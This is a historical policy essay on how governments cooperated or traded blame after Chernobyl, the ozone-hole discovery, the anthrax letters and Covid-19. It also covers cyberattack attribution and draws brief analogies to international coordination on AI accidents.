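Soviet television announced the accident that evening in a few sentences. The announcement, quoted in RFE/RL's *Breaking The News*, said that an accident had damaged a reactor and that people were injured, but did not mention radiation. Without more information, foreigners guessed, and an American news agency reported 2,000 deaths. When Soviet officials gave the figure as two, the whole American intelligence community thought it "preposterous", according to a memorandum that the National Security Archive obtained. Two was the correct number for the first day, but American officials had little reason to believe it after the Soviet lies about Sverdlovsk and flight 007.

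Soviet officials were concealing much else. The Politburo's secret records for 12 May list 10,198 people in hospital for examination or treatment, 345 of them with symptoms of radiation sickness. Alla Yaroshinskaya, the journalist and member of parliament who copied those records in 1991, points out that the health ministry had just raised the permitted dose of radiation tenfold, and that hospitals then began to discharge many people.

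The G7 leaders met in Tokyo in the first week of May. In their *Statement on the Implications of the Chernobyl Nuclear Accident* (1986), they said that each of their countries met "exacting standards" and accepted a duty to report accidents promptly, and complained that the Soviet Union had not reported Chernobyl promptly. They also urged governments to negotiate a convention requiring them to report nuclear accidents and exchange information about them.

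Blaming Soviet engineering also suited governments that wanted to keep their own reactors. The day after the Soviet announcement, Japan's trade ministry described the plant as a type unique to the Soviet Union and said that such an accident "would be unthinkable in Japan", according to The Asahi Shimbun's *Papers show ministry played down Chernobyl nuclear disaster*. The Japan Times (2017) reported from the same declassified files that officials had deleted the words "radiation" and "concerns" from a draft of the Tokyo statement. The criticism of the design was partly fair, because the nuclear reaction in a Chernobyl-type reactor could speed up as cooling water turned to steam, and the plant lacked the kind of containment building common in the West.

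The Asahi Shimbun reports that the United States was at first reluctant to criticize Moscow in the Tokyo statement because it did not want to push the Soviet Union into a corner during arms talks. Speakes (1986), in *Statement by Principal Deputy Press Secretary Speakes*, announced that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, a civilian agency, would lead the US response at home.

But American officials also saw an opportunity. White House guidance of 6 May, now in the Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron May 1986 (1)* (1986), suggested that the government's foreign broadcasters run programmes about the Soviet Union's failure to warn its own people and its neighbours. Over the following weeks, they were to cite Soviet secrecy as a reason to insist on verification in arms agreements, without appearing to exploit the accident for political gain. The next day Jack Matlock, the chief Soviet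 specialist on the National Security Council staff, warned in *A Strategy for U.S.-Soviet Relations* (1986) that open exploitation could turn European opinion against the United States and make it harder for Gorbachev to draw sensible conclusions. In a letter he drafted for Reagan to send to Gorbachev, Matlock called learning from industrial accidents "a common problem of all industrialized nations".

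The papers from that week show the same few officials preparing both blame and cooperation. The officials toned down the blame as much for tactical reasons as out of generosity.

### Gorbachev's address and the Vienna meetings

Gorbachev did not speak publicly about the Chernobyl accident until 14 May 1986, when he gave a televised address (Gorbachev 1986, *Выступление М.С.Горбачева по советскому телевидению (Чернобыль)*). He reported nine deaths and said that 299 people were in hospital with radiation sickness. He then accused some NATO governments, especially the American one, of running an unbridled anti-Soviet campaign to discredit his disarmament proposals. He dismissed the complaint about missing information as contrived, and claimed that the United States had taken ten days to tell its own Congress about the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. He did not apologize to the countries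 that received fallout.

Yet the same speech contained four proposals: an international system for reporting nuclear accidents and helping the countries that suffered them, a special conference in Vienna, more money and staff for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and a larger role for other United Nations bodies. The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

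The White House answered the same day. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1986), it called Gorbachev's charges unfounded and attributed any false press reports to "extreme secrecy" in Moscow, but said that the safety proposals deserved the most serious consideration. In a private memorandum, the State Department called his tone bitter and his remark about Three Mile Island false. The memorandum is in the Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron May 1986 (2)* (1986), along with a note that Reagan thought the proposals sounded like what the Tokyo summit had asked for. They did resemble the summit's request, so each side could now support the convention as its own idea.

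Gorbachev soon went further in a letter to Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general (Gorbachev, 1986, *Letter from Mr. M. Gorbachev*). He wanted the agency to draw up safety recommendations for power stations, with national "and, where appropriate, international verification" that states followed them. He also thought governments should settle the question of damage from accidents, including what he called moral and psychological damage. He sent Margaret Thatcher a letter with much the same text.

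The IAEA's governing board commissioned the treaties on 21 May. According to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), experts from 62 states met in Vienna on 21 July and adopted both drafts by consensus on 15 August.

Ten days later, Soviet scientists explained the accident to foreign specialists in front of television crews. Gittus (1986), a British participant, records in *IAEA Post Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* that Blix opened the meeting by drawing parallels with the agency's work after Three Mile Island. Valery Legasov, the chemist who led the Soviet delegation, spoke for about five hours. His candour astonished the audience, which had expected evasion. At the IAEA conference the following month, a delegate complained about the early delay but acknowledged the "copious information" that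 the Soviet delegation had supplied in August.

Legasov's account was still slanted, putting most of the blame on operators who had broken the rules and much less on the reactor. The Politburo knew the design was also at fault. On 3 July the head of its investigating commission had reported that reactors of this type were "potentially dangerous" by design, as Savranskaya documents, and had proposed building no more of them. The IAEA's safety advisers largely accepted the Soviet version in 1986 but gave the design much more of the blame in a revised report in 1992. The foreign experts had a sound basis for calling Chernobyl an accident but an incomplete explanation of it. That was enough for an agreement about warnings, but an agreement about how to build reactors would have required a fuller explanation.

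### What the two conventions require

A special session of the IAEA's general conference adopted both conventions and opened them for signature on 26 September 1986. According to the United Nations' *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), the notification treaty, which needed the consent of only three states, took effect on 27 October.

The notification convention covers reactors, fuel plants, nuclear waste, the transport of fuel, and radioactive materials used in medicine, industry and spacecraft. If an accident involving any of these releases material that crosses a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State", the government responsible must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the states that may be affected. It must then tell them when and where the accident happened, the suspected cause, what has escaped, the weather forecast, and what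 protective measures it plans. A country without nuclear plants that borders a nuclear state outside the convention can also ask the IAEA to help it set up its own radiation monitors, in case its neighbour hides an accident.

The text sets no threshold for "significance" and no deadline in hours, so a government with a burning reactor decides for itself whether the accident is significant and how quickly to report it. The government must warn other governments, but not the people living next to the plant. The list of facilities omits nuclear weapons. A separate article says only that states "may" report other nuclear accidents, although the five recognized nuclear powers declared that they would do so voluntarily. Disputes can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless a party has opted out.

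Under the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), any party may ask the others for help. A state that is asked must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms, but it does not have to send anything. The requesting state is in overall charge of the help on its own territory.

Neither convention sets safety standards, provides for reactor inspections or requires governments to pay for damage abroad. The Soviet Union never compensated any foreign victims, including the Swedish reindeer herders whose animals were too radioactive to sell.

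If the notification convention had been in force in April 1986, it might have brought the Soviet announcement forward by a day or so. But Moscow could not have reported on the morning of 26 April what the Politburo did not yet know. The duty to notify also depends on a government's willingness to admit an accident. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear fuel reprocessing plant. Russia denied any accident there. The amounts reaching Europe were harmless, so Russia could also have argued that the convention did not apply.

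### Why blame did not prevent agreement

The G7's main complaint was that the Soviet Union had failed to report the accident, so it proposed that all countries be required to report nuclear accidents. Soviet leaders could accept this rule without admitting past wrongdoing, because it covered future accidents and also bound the United States. If the main complaint had been that the Soviet Union could not run reactors safely, the matching remedy would have been foreign control over Soviet reactors, which Gorbachev would have found much harder to accept.

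It also helped that Chernobyl was an accident and that the plant, unlike the one at Sverdlovsk, was legal and of a kind Western countries also had. American officials could compare the accident with their own at Three Mile Island.

Fallout from Chernobyl gave Sweden evidence of the accident and a reason to care about it. Without the fallout, the Soviet Union might have hidden the accident for a long time, as it hid the 1957 explosion of a nuclear waste tank in the Urals until 1989. But cross-border harm alone does not produce quick agreement. Fallout from the Castle Bravo test reached Japanese fishermen and then the whole world, and the test ban still took nine more years.

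The IAEA's existence best explains the speed of the negotiations. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and international coordination that draws five conditions for successful warning shots from cases like this one, argues that governments would otherwise have needed years. The Soviet Union already belonged to the agency and might have refused a conference that the West organized. The agency's staff understood reactors and could draft treaties. They could also start from the voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents and on emergency help that the IAEA had written after Three Mile Island. On 3 May, the State Department advised building directly on those guidelines, according to files in the Reagan Library. This is Kingdon's policy window almost exactly as he described it, since specialists already had a proposal and an accident made ministers want it. The explanation is weakened by the fact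 that the IAEA also existed in 1979 and 2011, when accidents produced no such treaties.

Gorbachev's wish for openness, the explanation later writers favor, probably does account for the frankness of the August meeting. But it doesn't fit the first two weeks well, because his government hid the accident and he was defensive when he did speak. Flight 007 is also evidence that he wasn't indispensable. In 1984, when Konstantin Chernenko led the Soviet Union and East-West relations were at their worst in twenty years, the UN's aviation agency unanimously adopted a rule against shooting at airliners. If an older and more suspicious Soviet leadership could accept a general rule after that incident, it might have accepted a duty to report reactor accidents too.

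Both rules were negotiated through an agency, and both required little of governments. The conventions obliged them to notify other states of accidents and to answer requests for help. More demanding measures were left out, and each omission protected something that at least one powerful government wanted to keep. The State Department doubted that states would agree to compulsory safety inspections and worried that these would interfere with the IAEA's weapons inspections. The treaties also omitted compensation and Gorbachev's idea of international checks, and the binding duty to notify did not cover weapons.

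Governments also stood to gain from the conventions because frightened voters were turning against nuclear power. A delegate told the IAEA conference in September that Chernobyl had dealt the industry "a near-fatal blow" and that its future was at stake, along with poorer countries' hopes of cheap electricity. Washington and Moscow both wanted to keep building reactors and needed to reassure people who lived near them. In Vienna, this shared commercial interest may have been a stronger reason to cooperate than the shared danger.

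States therefore seem to have agreed to the treaties' terms because those terms demanded little of them, and the treaties took only five months because of the IAEA. Blame did little harm because a general rule that was easy to accept could forbid the conduct in question. States might reach a similar agreement about warnings after an AI accident, which is roughly the purpose of the incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026. It would be a mistake to expect the same agreement to cover what the laboratories build.

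### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Two accidents in countries friendly to the West help to test these explanations.

| | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Fukushima, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | Faulty equipment and operators' mistakes | Design flaws and operators' mistakes | Earthquake and tsunami, poor preparation |
| **Fallout abroad** | Negligible | Heavy in parts of Europe | Mostly over the Pacific, slight elsewhere |
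| **Great-power blame** | None | Strong | Little |
| **Missing rule** | No treaty duty to warn, but little need for one | No treaty duty to warn | The duty to warn already existed |
| **International result** | Voluntary guidelines and safety visits | Two binding conventions | A voluntary action plan |

At Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, a cooling failure on 28 March 1979 melted part of a reactor's core. The plant released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left the area. The reforms were mostly in the United States, where operators founded a body to inspect one another's plants and the government tightened training and emergency planning. The Option Space finds a great deal of curiosity abroad but no demand for a treaty. The IAEA began sending teams of experts to plants whose governments invited them. This modest work produced the guidelines behind the 1986 conventions,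 and the American operators' body became the model for a worldwide association after Chernobyl.

Fukushima is harder to reconcile with the idea that blame is the main obstacle to cooperation. In March 2011 a tsunami disabled the cooling at a Japanese plant, and three reactors melted down. The accident happened in an open society on good terms with most nuclear states, and the IAEA had far more staff and experience than in 1986. Even so, governments agreed only on a voluntary plan. In late 2013 Switzerland proposed a binding amendment that would have required safety improvements at existing plants, but the United States and Russia were among its opponents. A diplomatic conference in February 2015 adopted a declaration of principles instead. States had already adopted the binding rules that demanded little of them, so any new one would have had to demand much more.

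Blame after Chernobyl gave other countries an excuse to think they had nothing to learn from the accident, though it did not damage the treaties. A Japanese official who had worked on the Tokyo summit later told The Japan Times that nobody in the government or industry had thought Japan's plants might be dangerous too. Kazuhiko Togo, a former diplomat, told The Asahi Shimbun that officials had probably been overconfident because the accident happened in the Soviet Union. In 1988 the IAEA asked its members to prepare for severe accidents, but Japan did not require its operators to do so. This does not prove that blaming the Soviet Union led to the Fukushima accident, since Japan's regulators had other reasons to be lax, including their closeness to the industry. An AI company could easily make the same argument about a rival's careless laboratory.

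### The ozone treaties, from hypothesis to phase-out

The ozone negotiations began from a theory. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the layer of ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because they were stable and nontoxic. Because they are so stable, CFCs drift up unchanged to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and forms chlorine monoxide, which then reacts with a free oxygen atom and releases the chlorine to begin again. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

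The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, as did Canada and some Nordic countries. The European Community did less, and total use began to rise again in the 1980s as other applications grew.

On 22 March 1985, twenty states and the European Community signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. The United States and the Soviet Union were among them. The parties promised to take "appropriate measures" to protect health and the environment, do research and exchange data, but they did not limit any chemicals. They also agreed to keep negotiating towards a protocol with controls, if possible by 1987.

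Eight weeks later, on 16 May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that October ozone levels above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by around 40 per cent since the 1960s. No model had predicted the drop. Some scientists suspected chlorine, while others thought changes in the sun or the movement of polar air might be responsible.

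Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before anyone had settled that argument. It froze consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from the middle of 1989, then cut it by a fifth from 1993 and by half from 1998. It also froze consumption of three related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries with low consumption had an extra ten years to comply. Parties had to restrict trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out. A clause for factories already under construction accommodated the Soviet five-year plan, and the Soviet Union signed that December.

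Much of the decisive evidence arrived around the time states signed the Montreal Protocol. In August and September 1987, American research aircraft flew from southern Chile into the ozone hole. Measurements from an instrument designed by the Harvard chemist James Anderson showed that ozone fell sharply wherever chlorine monoxide rose. The most famous of these measurements comes from a flight on 16 September, the day of the signing, and the scientists announced their first results about two weeks later. In March 1988 an international panel organized by NASA concluded that chlorine from human activity was mainly responsible for the hole, and that ozone had also thinned over the northern countries where most CFC users lived. Within ten days the American company DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said it would stop making them.

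In London in June 1990, governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000 instead of only halving them. They also created a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes, a condition India and China had set for joining.

### How far the ozone hole moved the negotiators

Governments had decided to negotiate controls on ozone-depleting chemicals before the discovery of the ozone hole was published, and they signed the Montreal Protocol before they knew what had caused the hole. This sequence fits poorly with the popular history, in which scientists found the hole and frightened governments banned the chemicals responsible. It also fits poorly with The Option Space, which gives a more careful account but still says that the hole "essentially acted as a warning shot" that made a treaty urgent.

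Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, rejected the popular account that the ozone hole led to the Montreal Protocol. In *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), he wrote that the delegates never discussed Antarctica and relied on models of the global atmosphere. The hole did not fit those models, and scientists warned that it might be a local anomaly with another cause. Benedick gave more weight to an international scientific assessment published in 1986 and to a meeting in Würzburg in April 1987, where modellers from several countries compared their forecasts and found that they broadly agreed. He considered the protocol remarkable because governments accepted real costs to prevent a harm that nobody had yet proved.

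Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), also doubts that the hole drove the 1987 agreement. There were other pressures unrelated to the hole. An American environmental group had sued the Environmental Protection Agency over CFCs in 1984, and the settlement required the agency to decide by 1987 whether to regulate them further. American manufacturers expected new rules at home and preferred rules that would also bind their European competitors.

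Karen Litfin, by contrast, argues in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the hole changed the mood around the talks even though the delegates formally set it aside, because it made people more willing to act on a danger that science did not fully understand. This is plausible, since the negotiators would have read about the hole in newspapers, as would the United States senators who voted 80 to 2 for a strong treaty in June 1987. Benedick is an excellent source on what the delegates said, but a weaker one on why their governments gave them more ambitious instructions than in 1985. As a diplomat, he also has some reason to prefer an account in which diplomacy mattered more than luck.

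The effect of the hole is much clearer after 1987. Between the signing in Montreal and the London meeting, the parties moved from a 50 per cent cut to a ban because of the evidence that CFCs had caused the hole. Thatcher's government, which had resisted deep cuts, hosted an international conference in March 1989 to win support for them. The protocol made it easier to tighten the controls because it required the parties to review them in 1990 and at least every four years after that. When a treaty already exists, states can respond to a shock by changing its limits instead of negotiating a new treaty.

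Substitutes for CFCs also mattered, but they were not yet available in 1987. The Option Space says that DuPont had already developed profitable alternatives, but in 1986 the company said only that it could probably produce them in about five years if regulation created a market. It had largely stopped looking for them at the start of the decade. European officials nevertheless suspected that the Americans had secret substitutes and wanted a treaty to help sell them. Negotiators had no enemy to accuse, but they still distrusted their commercial rivals, and Benedick describes the quarrel between the United States and the European Community as the hardest part of the talks. Unlike in the Cold War disputes, nobody on either side thought a rival with more CFCs would be a military danger.

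### Humanity-level responses or technical cooperation

The Montreal Protocol closely matches the humanity-level column of the earlier table. Governments named a group of chemicals as the threat, said they wanted to protect human health and the environment, and limited their own industries. The protocol also does better than most such agreements on Hobson and Corry's question about who speaks for humanity and who bears the burden. The countries that had produced most of the CFCs had to cut first, and India and China refused the original terms and got better ones.

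It is less clear that anyone securitized the ozone layer. The measures were ordinary production limits, timetables and trade rules, and the American government reached its position partly by weighing costs and benefits. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) reports official estimates that the protocol would cost the United States about 21 billion dollars. The estimated benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, were so much higher that the country would have gained even by acting alone. Sears counted the ozone hole among his successes, but a country that would cut its emissions whatever others did has not had to put humanity ahead of itself. The case shows that great powers can cooperate when national and common interests align, but it is little evidence of what they do when the two conflict, as they would if a government thought that limits on AI might make it lose a military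 lead.

The Chernobyl conventions are further from a humanity-level response than the ozone agreements. They treat accidents as the threat, whoever owns the reactor, and they bind the accusing states as well as the accused. But they mainly benefit neighbouring states and the nuclear industry, and they leave each government in charge of its own plants. They are better described as technical cooperation between rivals. That is still much more than the Biological Weapons Convention gained from the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak.

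Gorbachev tried to use the accident to argue for nuclear arms control. In his television address he called it another warning that the nuclear age demanded new political thinking, and he wrote to Blix that its lessons should serve "mankind as a whole". He extended a Soviet halt to nuclear testing until 6 August, the anniversary of Hiroshima, and invited Reagan to meet him in a European capital or in Hiroshima to agree on a ban. This was fully a humanity-level proposal, because Gorbachev presented the weapons as the danger and a ban would have restrained both superpowers. It would also have required the United States to give up testing, which its government valued. State Department officials called the offer a lame attempt to change the subject. The United States went on testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

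## Covid-19 and cyberattacks: when the culprit is disputed, 2001 to 2026

### The anthrax letters

Swedish scientists traced the fallout from Chernobyl to the Soviet Union in about three hours, but American investigators needed six years to trace the anthrax mailed to two senators and several news organizations in September and October 2001. At least 22 people caught the disease and five died. The letters were dated September 11, 2001 and included the words "Death to America" and "Allah is great", so a foreign enemy was the obvious guess. According to the US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), investigators did not know in the early years whether the culprit was a state, a foreign terrorist organization, a domestic group or one person.

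Iraq attracted suspicion because it had produced anthrax as a weapon and had kept United Nations inspectors out since 1998. Emptywheel's blog post *Who First Spread the Iraqi Anthrax Claim?* (2008) recalls that in the last week of October, ABC News led with a claim that tests had found bentonite, a clay additive that supposedly pointed to Iraq. Federal officials said on 29 October that further tests had found none, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Under Anthrax Attack; Bioterror Source Unknown*. Bush administration officials also told the Los Angeles Times that they had seen no link to Iraq (*Answers in Anthrax Probe Only Yield More Questions*).

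George W. Bush's government never formally blamed Iraq for the anthrax letters, but it used them to argue that Iraq was dangerous. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell reminded the Security Council that less than a teaspoon of dry anthrax in an envelope had shut down the Senate, and he held up a small vial to show how little that was. The invasion began six weeks later. By then Congress had multiplied spending on biological defence.

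In 2007 genetic tests led the investigators to a flask in the US Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland. Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist there, was responsible for the flask. He killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges. The US Department of Justice concluded that Ivins had acted alone. The case never went to trial, and a National Academies panel found in 2011 that the science alone could not prove where the spores came from. The investigators had also spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill, before clearing him.

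By then American troops had been in Iraq for five years. The letters had made Iraq look more frightening, even though nobody had shown that Iraq sent them. They did not cause the war, since Bush had other reasons for it. The later finding led to much narrower measures. In 2010 Barack Obama ordered stricter security for the most dangerous germs, including checks on the people who handle them. The biodefence programme survived, although it had greatly increased the number of people with access to such germs.

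### Naming the virus

On 24 January 2020 Donald Trump thanked Xi Jinping on Twitter for China's "efforts and transparency" in handling a new coronavirus in Wuhan. By mid-March Trump was calling it the "Chinese virus", and Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, was calling it the "Wuhan virus". Free Malaysia Today's *Pompeo attacks 'Wuhan virus' disinformation campaign at G7* (2020) reports that a Beijing official had by then blamed American troops for bringing it into China. Scientists had learned little about the origin in those seven weeks. But Americans had begun to die in an election year, and Chinese officials had to answer for the Wuhan police reprimanding doctors who had warned their colleagues. Officials in both countries were assigning blame about ten months before an international team went to Wuhan to study the origin.

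The G7 foreign ministers met by video on 25 March and agreed that countries should work together to halt the virus. They issued no joint statement, and European officials said that Pompeo had insisted on the name "Wuhan virus", according to *G-7 foreign ministers spar over coronavirus amid pandemic* (Associated Press, 2020). American officials said that the ministers had never intended to issue one, and pointed out that the G7 finance ministers had used the name Covid-19 in a statement the day before. The name had divided America from its allies, but on 26 March Trump and Xi both took part in a G20 video summit and signed a statement with the other leaders promising a united front against a "common threat".

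The quarrel did more harm at the United Nations. On 23 March António Guterres, the secretary-general, called for a worldwide ceasefire so that aid could reach people in war zones, and 171 member states and observers backed a statement of support. France and Tunisia drafted a Security Council resolution supporting the call, but the United States would not accept even an indirect mention of the World Health Organization (WHO), which Trump accused of deferring to China, and China objected to American wording about transparency. The Council did not adopt the resolution until 1 July, when it did so unanimously after the drafters had removed both passages.

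In 2014, the UN Security Council called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace on the day of its first emergency meeting about it. The resolution was sponsored by 130 states and praised the WHO's leading role. Ebola was far less widespread than Covid-19, but no great power could blame another for it. Relations between Washington and Beijing were also better in 2014, so blame may not fully explain why the Council responded differently to the two diseases.

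The delay probably caused fewer deaths than it might appear. A month after the vote, the International Crisis Group's *Salvaging the Security Council's Coronavirus Response* (2020) judged that the ceasefire appeal had "fallen flat". Most armed groups ignored it, and there is little reason to think they would have obeyed the same text in April.

In 2003 China had also hidden the spread of SARS, a related disease, for several months, and foreign governments and the WHO openly criticized it. Two years later the WHO's members, including the United States and China, rewrote the International Health Regulations, which now require governments to report a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. Governments had responded to Chernobyl in a similar way, by turning a complaint about secrecy into a general duty to report. But SARS killed fewer than 800 people, none of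 them in the United States. In 2020 the United States and China were already fighting a trade war, and because the duty to report already existed, American officials could accuse China of breaking it.

### Where the virus came from

There are two main accounts of where Covid-19 came from. In one, the virus passed from bats to people, perhaps through animals on sale at a market in Wuhan where many of the first known patients had worked or shopped. In the other, it escaped from a laboratory, most likely the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which collected and studied bat coronaviruses. A laboratory origin could mean that researchers had altered the virus, or merely that a researcher caught a natural virus.

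A joint team of Chinese and foreign experts visited Wuhan in early 2021 and called a laboratory leak "extremely unlikely". Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the WHO's director-general, thought the team had dismissed the idea too quickly and set up a new advisory group of 27 scientists. The group's final report, which WHO (2025) summarizes, found that the weight of the available evidence suggested a spillover from animals. But China had not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in the markets, or information about work and safety at the laboratories. Tedros therefore said that all hypotheses must remain open. In February 2026 most of the group's members repeated the finding in *COVID's origins*, published in Nature, and added that most of the peer-reviewed evidence favours an animal source.

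American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of Covid-19. According to ProPublica, the FBI favours a laboratory incident with moderate confidence and the Energy Department does so with low confidence. The CIA joined them in January 2025, CBS News reported in *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak*. The CIA's analysts had re-examined existing intelligence without receiving anything new, and said that a laboratory origin and a natural one both remained plausible.

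| Body | More likely origin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **FBI** | Laboratory incident | Moderate |
| **Energy Department** | Laboratory incident | Low |
| **CIA, since January 2025** | Laboratory incident | Low |
| **National Intelligence Council and four other US agencies, as of 2023** | Infected animal | Low |
| **WHO advisory group, 2025** | Infected animal | Laboratory leak still possible |

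Foreign governments have also kept assessments to themselves. German newspapers reported in March 2025 that Germany's foreign intelligence service had in 2020 put the probability of a laboratory origin at 80 to 95 per cent, and that the chancellor's office had not published this. *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service at the University of Minnesota, reports that the WHO asked governments for their intelligence reports but that neither it nor its scientific advisers had received any by mid-2025. The scientists therefore lacked evidence from the accusing governments as well as from China.

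In June 2026, just before leaving office as director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard dropped the caveats about Covid-19's origin. Her office's *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID* treated the laboratory origin as established. It accused Anthony Fauci, who had led the main American institute for infectious disease research, of paying for dangerous work in Wuhan and manipulating the intelligence agencies' assessments. The records released with it are less conclusive. In one of them, a May 2020 report, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a government weapons laboratory, found that the Wuhan institute had everything needed for an accidental release of a modified virus. But they gave "equal weight" to a modified virus that leaked, a natural virus that leaked, and natural emergence.

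That description comes from U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe*. The campaign group has pressed the laboratory hypothesis for years, so its finding that Gabbard's press release goes further than the documents carries some weight. A CIA officer, James Erdman, had testified a month earlier that managers at the agency altered or buried findings that favoured a leak. The CIA called his testimony dishonest theatre, and Erdman acknowledged that he had found no explicit evidence of a coordinated cover-up.

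American agencies have not seriously disputed intent. In 2023 all of them judged that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon, and Gabbard's office describes an "unintentional lab leak" in ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* (2026). If Covid-19 did escape from a laboratory, it was an accident in a rival's laboratory, much like the second version of the blackout. Yet Tom Cotton, who chaired the Senate's intelligence committee, did not treat it as a common danger. He responded to the CIA's low-confidence finding by saying that the most important thing now was "to make China pay for unleashing a plague on the world".

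China has little to gain from opening its records. It would face lawsuits and demands for compensation if they pointed to a leak, and if they showed nothing, accusers who remember the Soviet Union's long deception over Sverdlovsk could say that officials had removed the evidence. In April 2020 Australia's government called for an independent inquiry, and within weeks China put duties of about 80 per cent on Australian barley, officially because exporters were selling it too cheaply. That may have discouraged other governments from calling for one too. Chernobyl's radioactive dust reached Sweden without Moscow's consent, but the best evidence about a laboratory accident, with a virus or with an AI system, is likely to be in the laboratory's own records, which foreigners can see only if the host government lets them.

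The penalties have been milder than the rhetoric. In March 2025 a federal judge awarded the state of Missouri about $24 billion against China and several Chinese bodies, which had not defended the case. The award was for China's hoarding of protective equipment, because the appeal court had thrown out the claims about how the pandemic began. In May 2025 Trump stopped federal funding in China and other countries with weak oversight for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which can make germs more harmful or infectious. The same order suspended such funding in the United States until officials had written stricter rules. So part of the response to a suspected Chinese accident was to restrain American laboratories, although no government has proposed an inspectorate that would cover both countries.

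### Vaccine scarcity and the Pandemic Agreement

Much of what went wrong in the pandemic happened between countries that were not blaming each other, so the quarrel over Wuhan cannot explain every failure of cooperation. COVAX, the international scheme for buying and sharing vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach its first billion until January 2022. The Option Space attributes the shortfall to poor coordination, broken supply chains and vaccine nationalism, in which rich countries bought up supplies for their own citizens.

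Canada ordered several times as many vaccine doses as it had people. In March 2021 Italy stopped a shipment of 250,000 doses to Australia, and India, home to the largest manufacturer, held back exports when its hospitals began to overflow. None of these governments thought the countries going without had caused the pandemic. They would probably have done the same if everyone had known from the start that the virus had a natural origin.

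Scarcity also shaped the WHO Pandemic Agreement. Member states decided in December 2021 to negotiate it and adopted it at the World Health Assembly on 20 May 2025. The WHO describes the agreement as legally binding, but it is not yet in force. According to the WHO, countries cannot sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the products made from them. It will take effect only after sixty countries have ratified it.

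Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous germs. In return, participating drug companies would set aside some of the resulting vaccines, tests and medicines for the WHO to distribute. The target during a pandemic is a fifth of production, with at least half of that donated. Poorer countries remember supplying samples and then waiting for vaccines, while richer ones worry that the annex would slow research and drive companies away.

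The negotiators missed their deadline of May 2026. Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New 'Method'* reported that every member state supported giving them more time. In September they were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, which laboratories and databases should take part, and who should oversee the system, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), written for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. Delegates described the mood as calm. After two more weeks of talks in November, the Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, spoke of considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment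 to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the assembly of May 2027 as the new target. These disputes are mostly between countries that make vaccines and countries that do not, and have little to do with the origin of Covid-19.

The absence of the United States has more to do with blame, though American politics matters at least as much. In 2020 Trump announced that the country would leave the WHO. Joe Biden cancelled the withdrawal in January 2021, and his officials took part in the negotiations. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he signed a new order to leave, citing the WHO's finances and its handling of a pandemic "that arose out of Wuhan", and American negotiators stopped attending. The withdrawal took effect a year later. The evidence about Wuhan changed much less between 2021 and 2025 than American policy did. Biden's officials also complained about Chinese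 secrecy but still negotiated, so an accusation against China was not enough on its own to keep the United States away.

Blame seems to have done the clearest damage to the inquiry into the virus's origin and to the wording of joint statements. It gave American opponents of the WHO a popular argument, but many of them already disliked international bodies before 2020. China supported the pandemic agreement in 2025, much as the Soviet Union had joined the conventions after Chernobyl.

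### How governments attribute cyberattacks

Governments have more practice at attributing cyberattacks than pandemics. Investigators begin with technical evidence, such as code that resembles earlier malware, the servers the intruders rented, and the hours they worked. One clue is rarely enough to identify the attacker, because anyone can copy code or rent a server abroad. When hackers disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, their software contained traces that pointed to North Korea. Researchers found that someone had forged them, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

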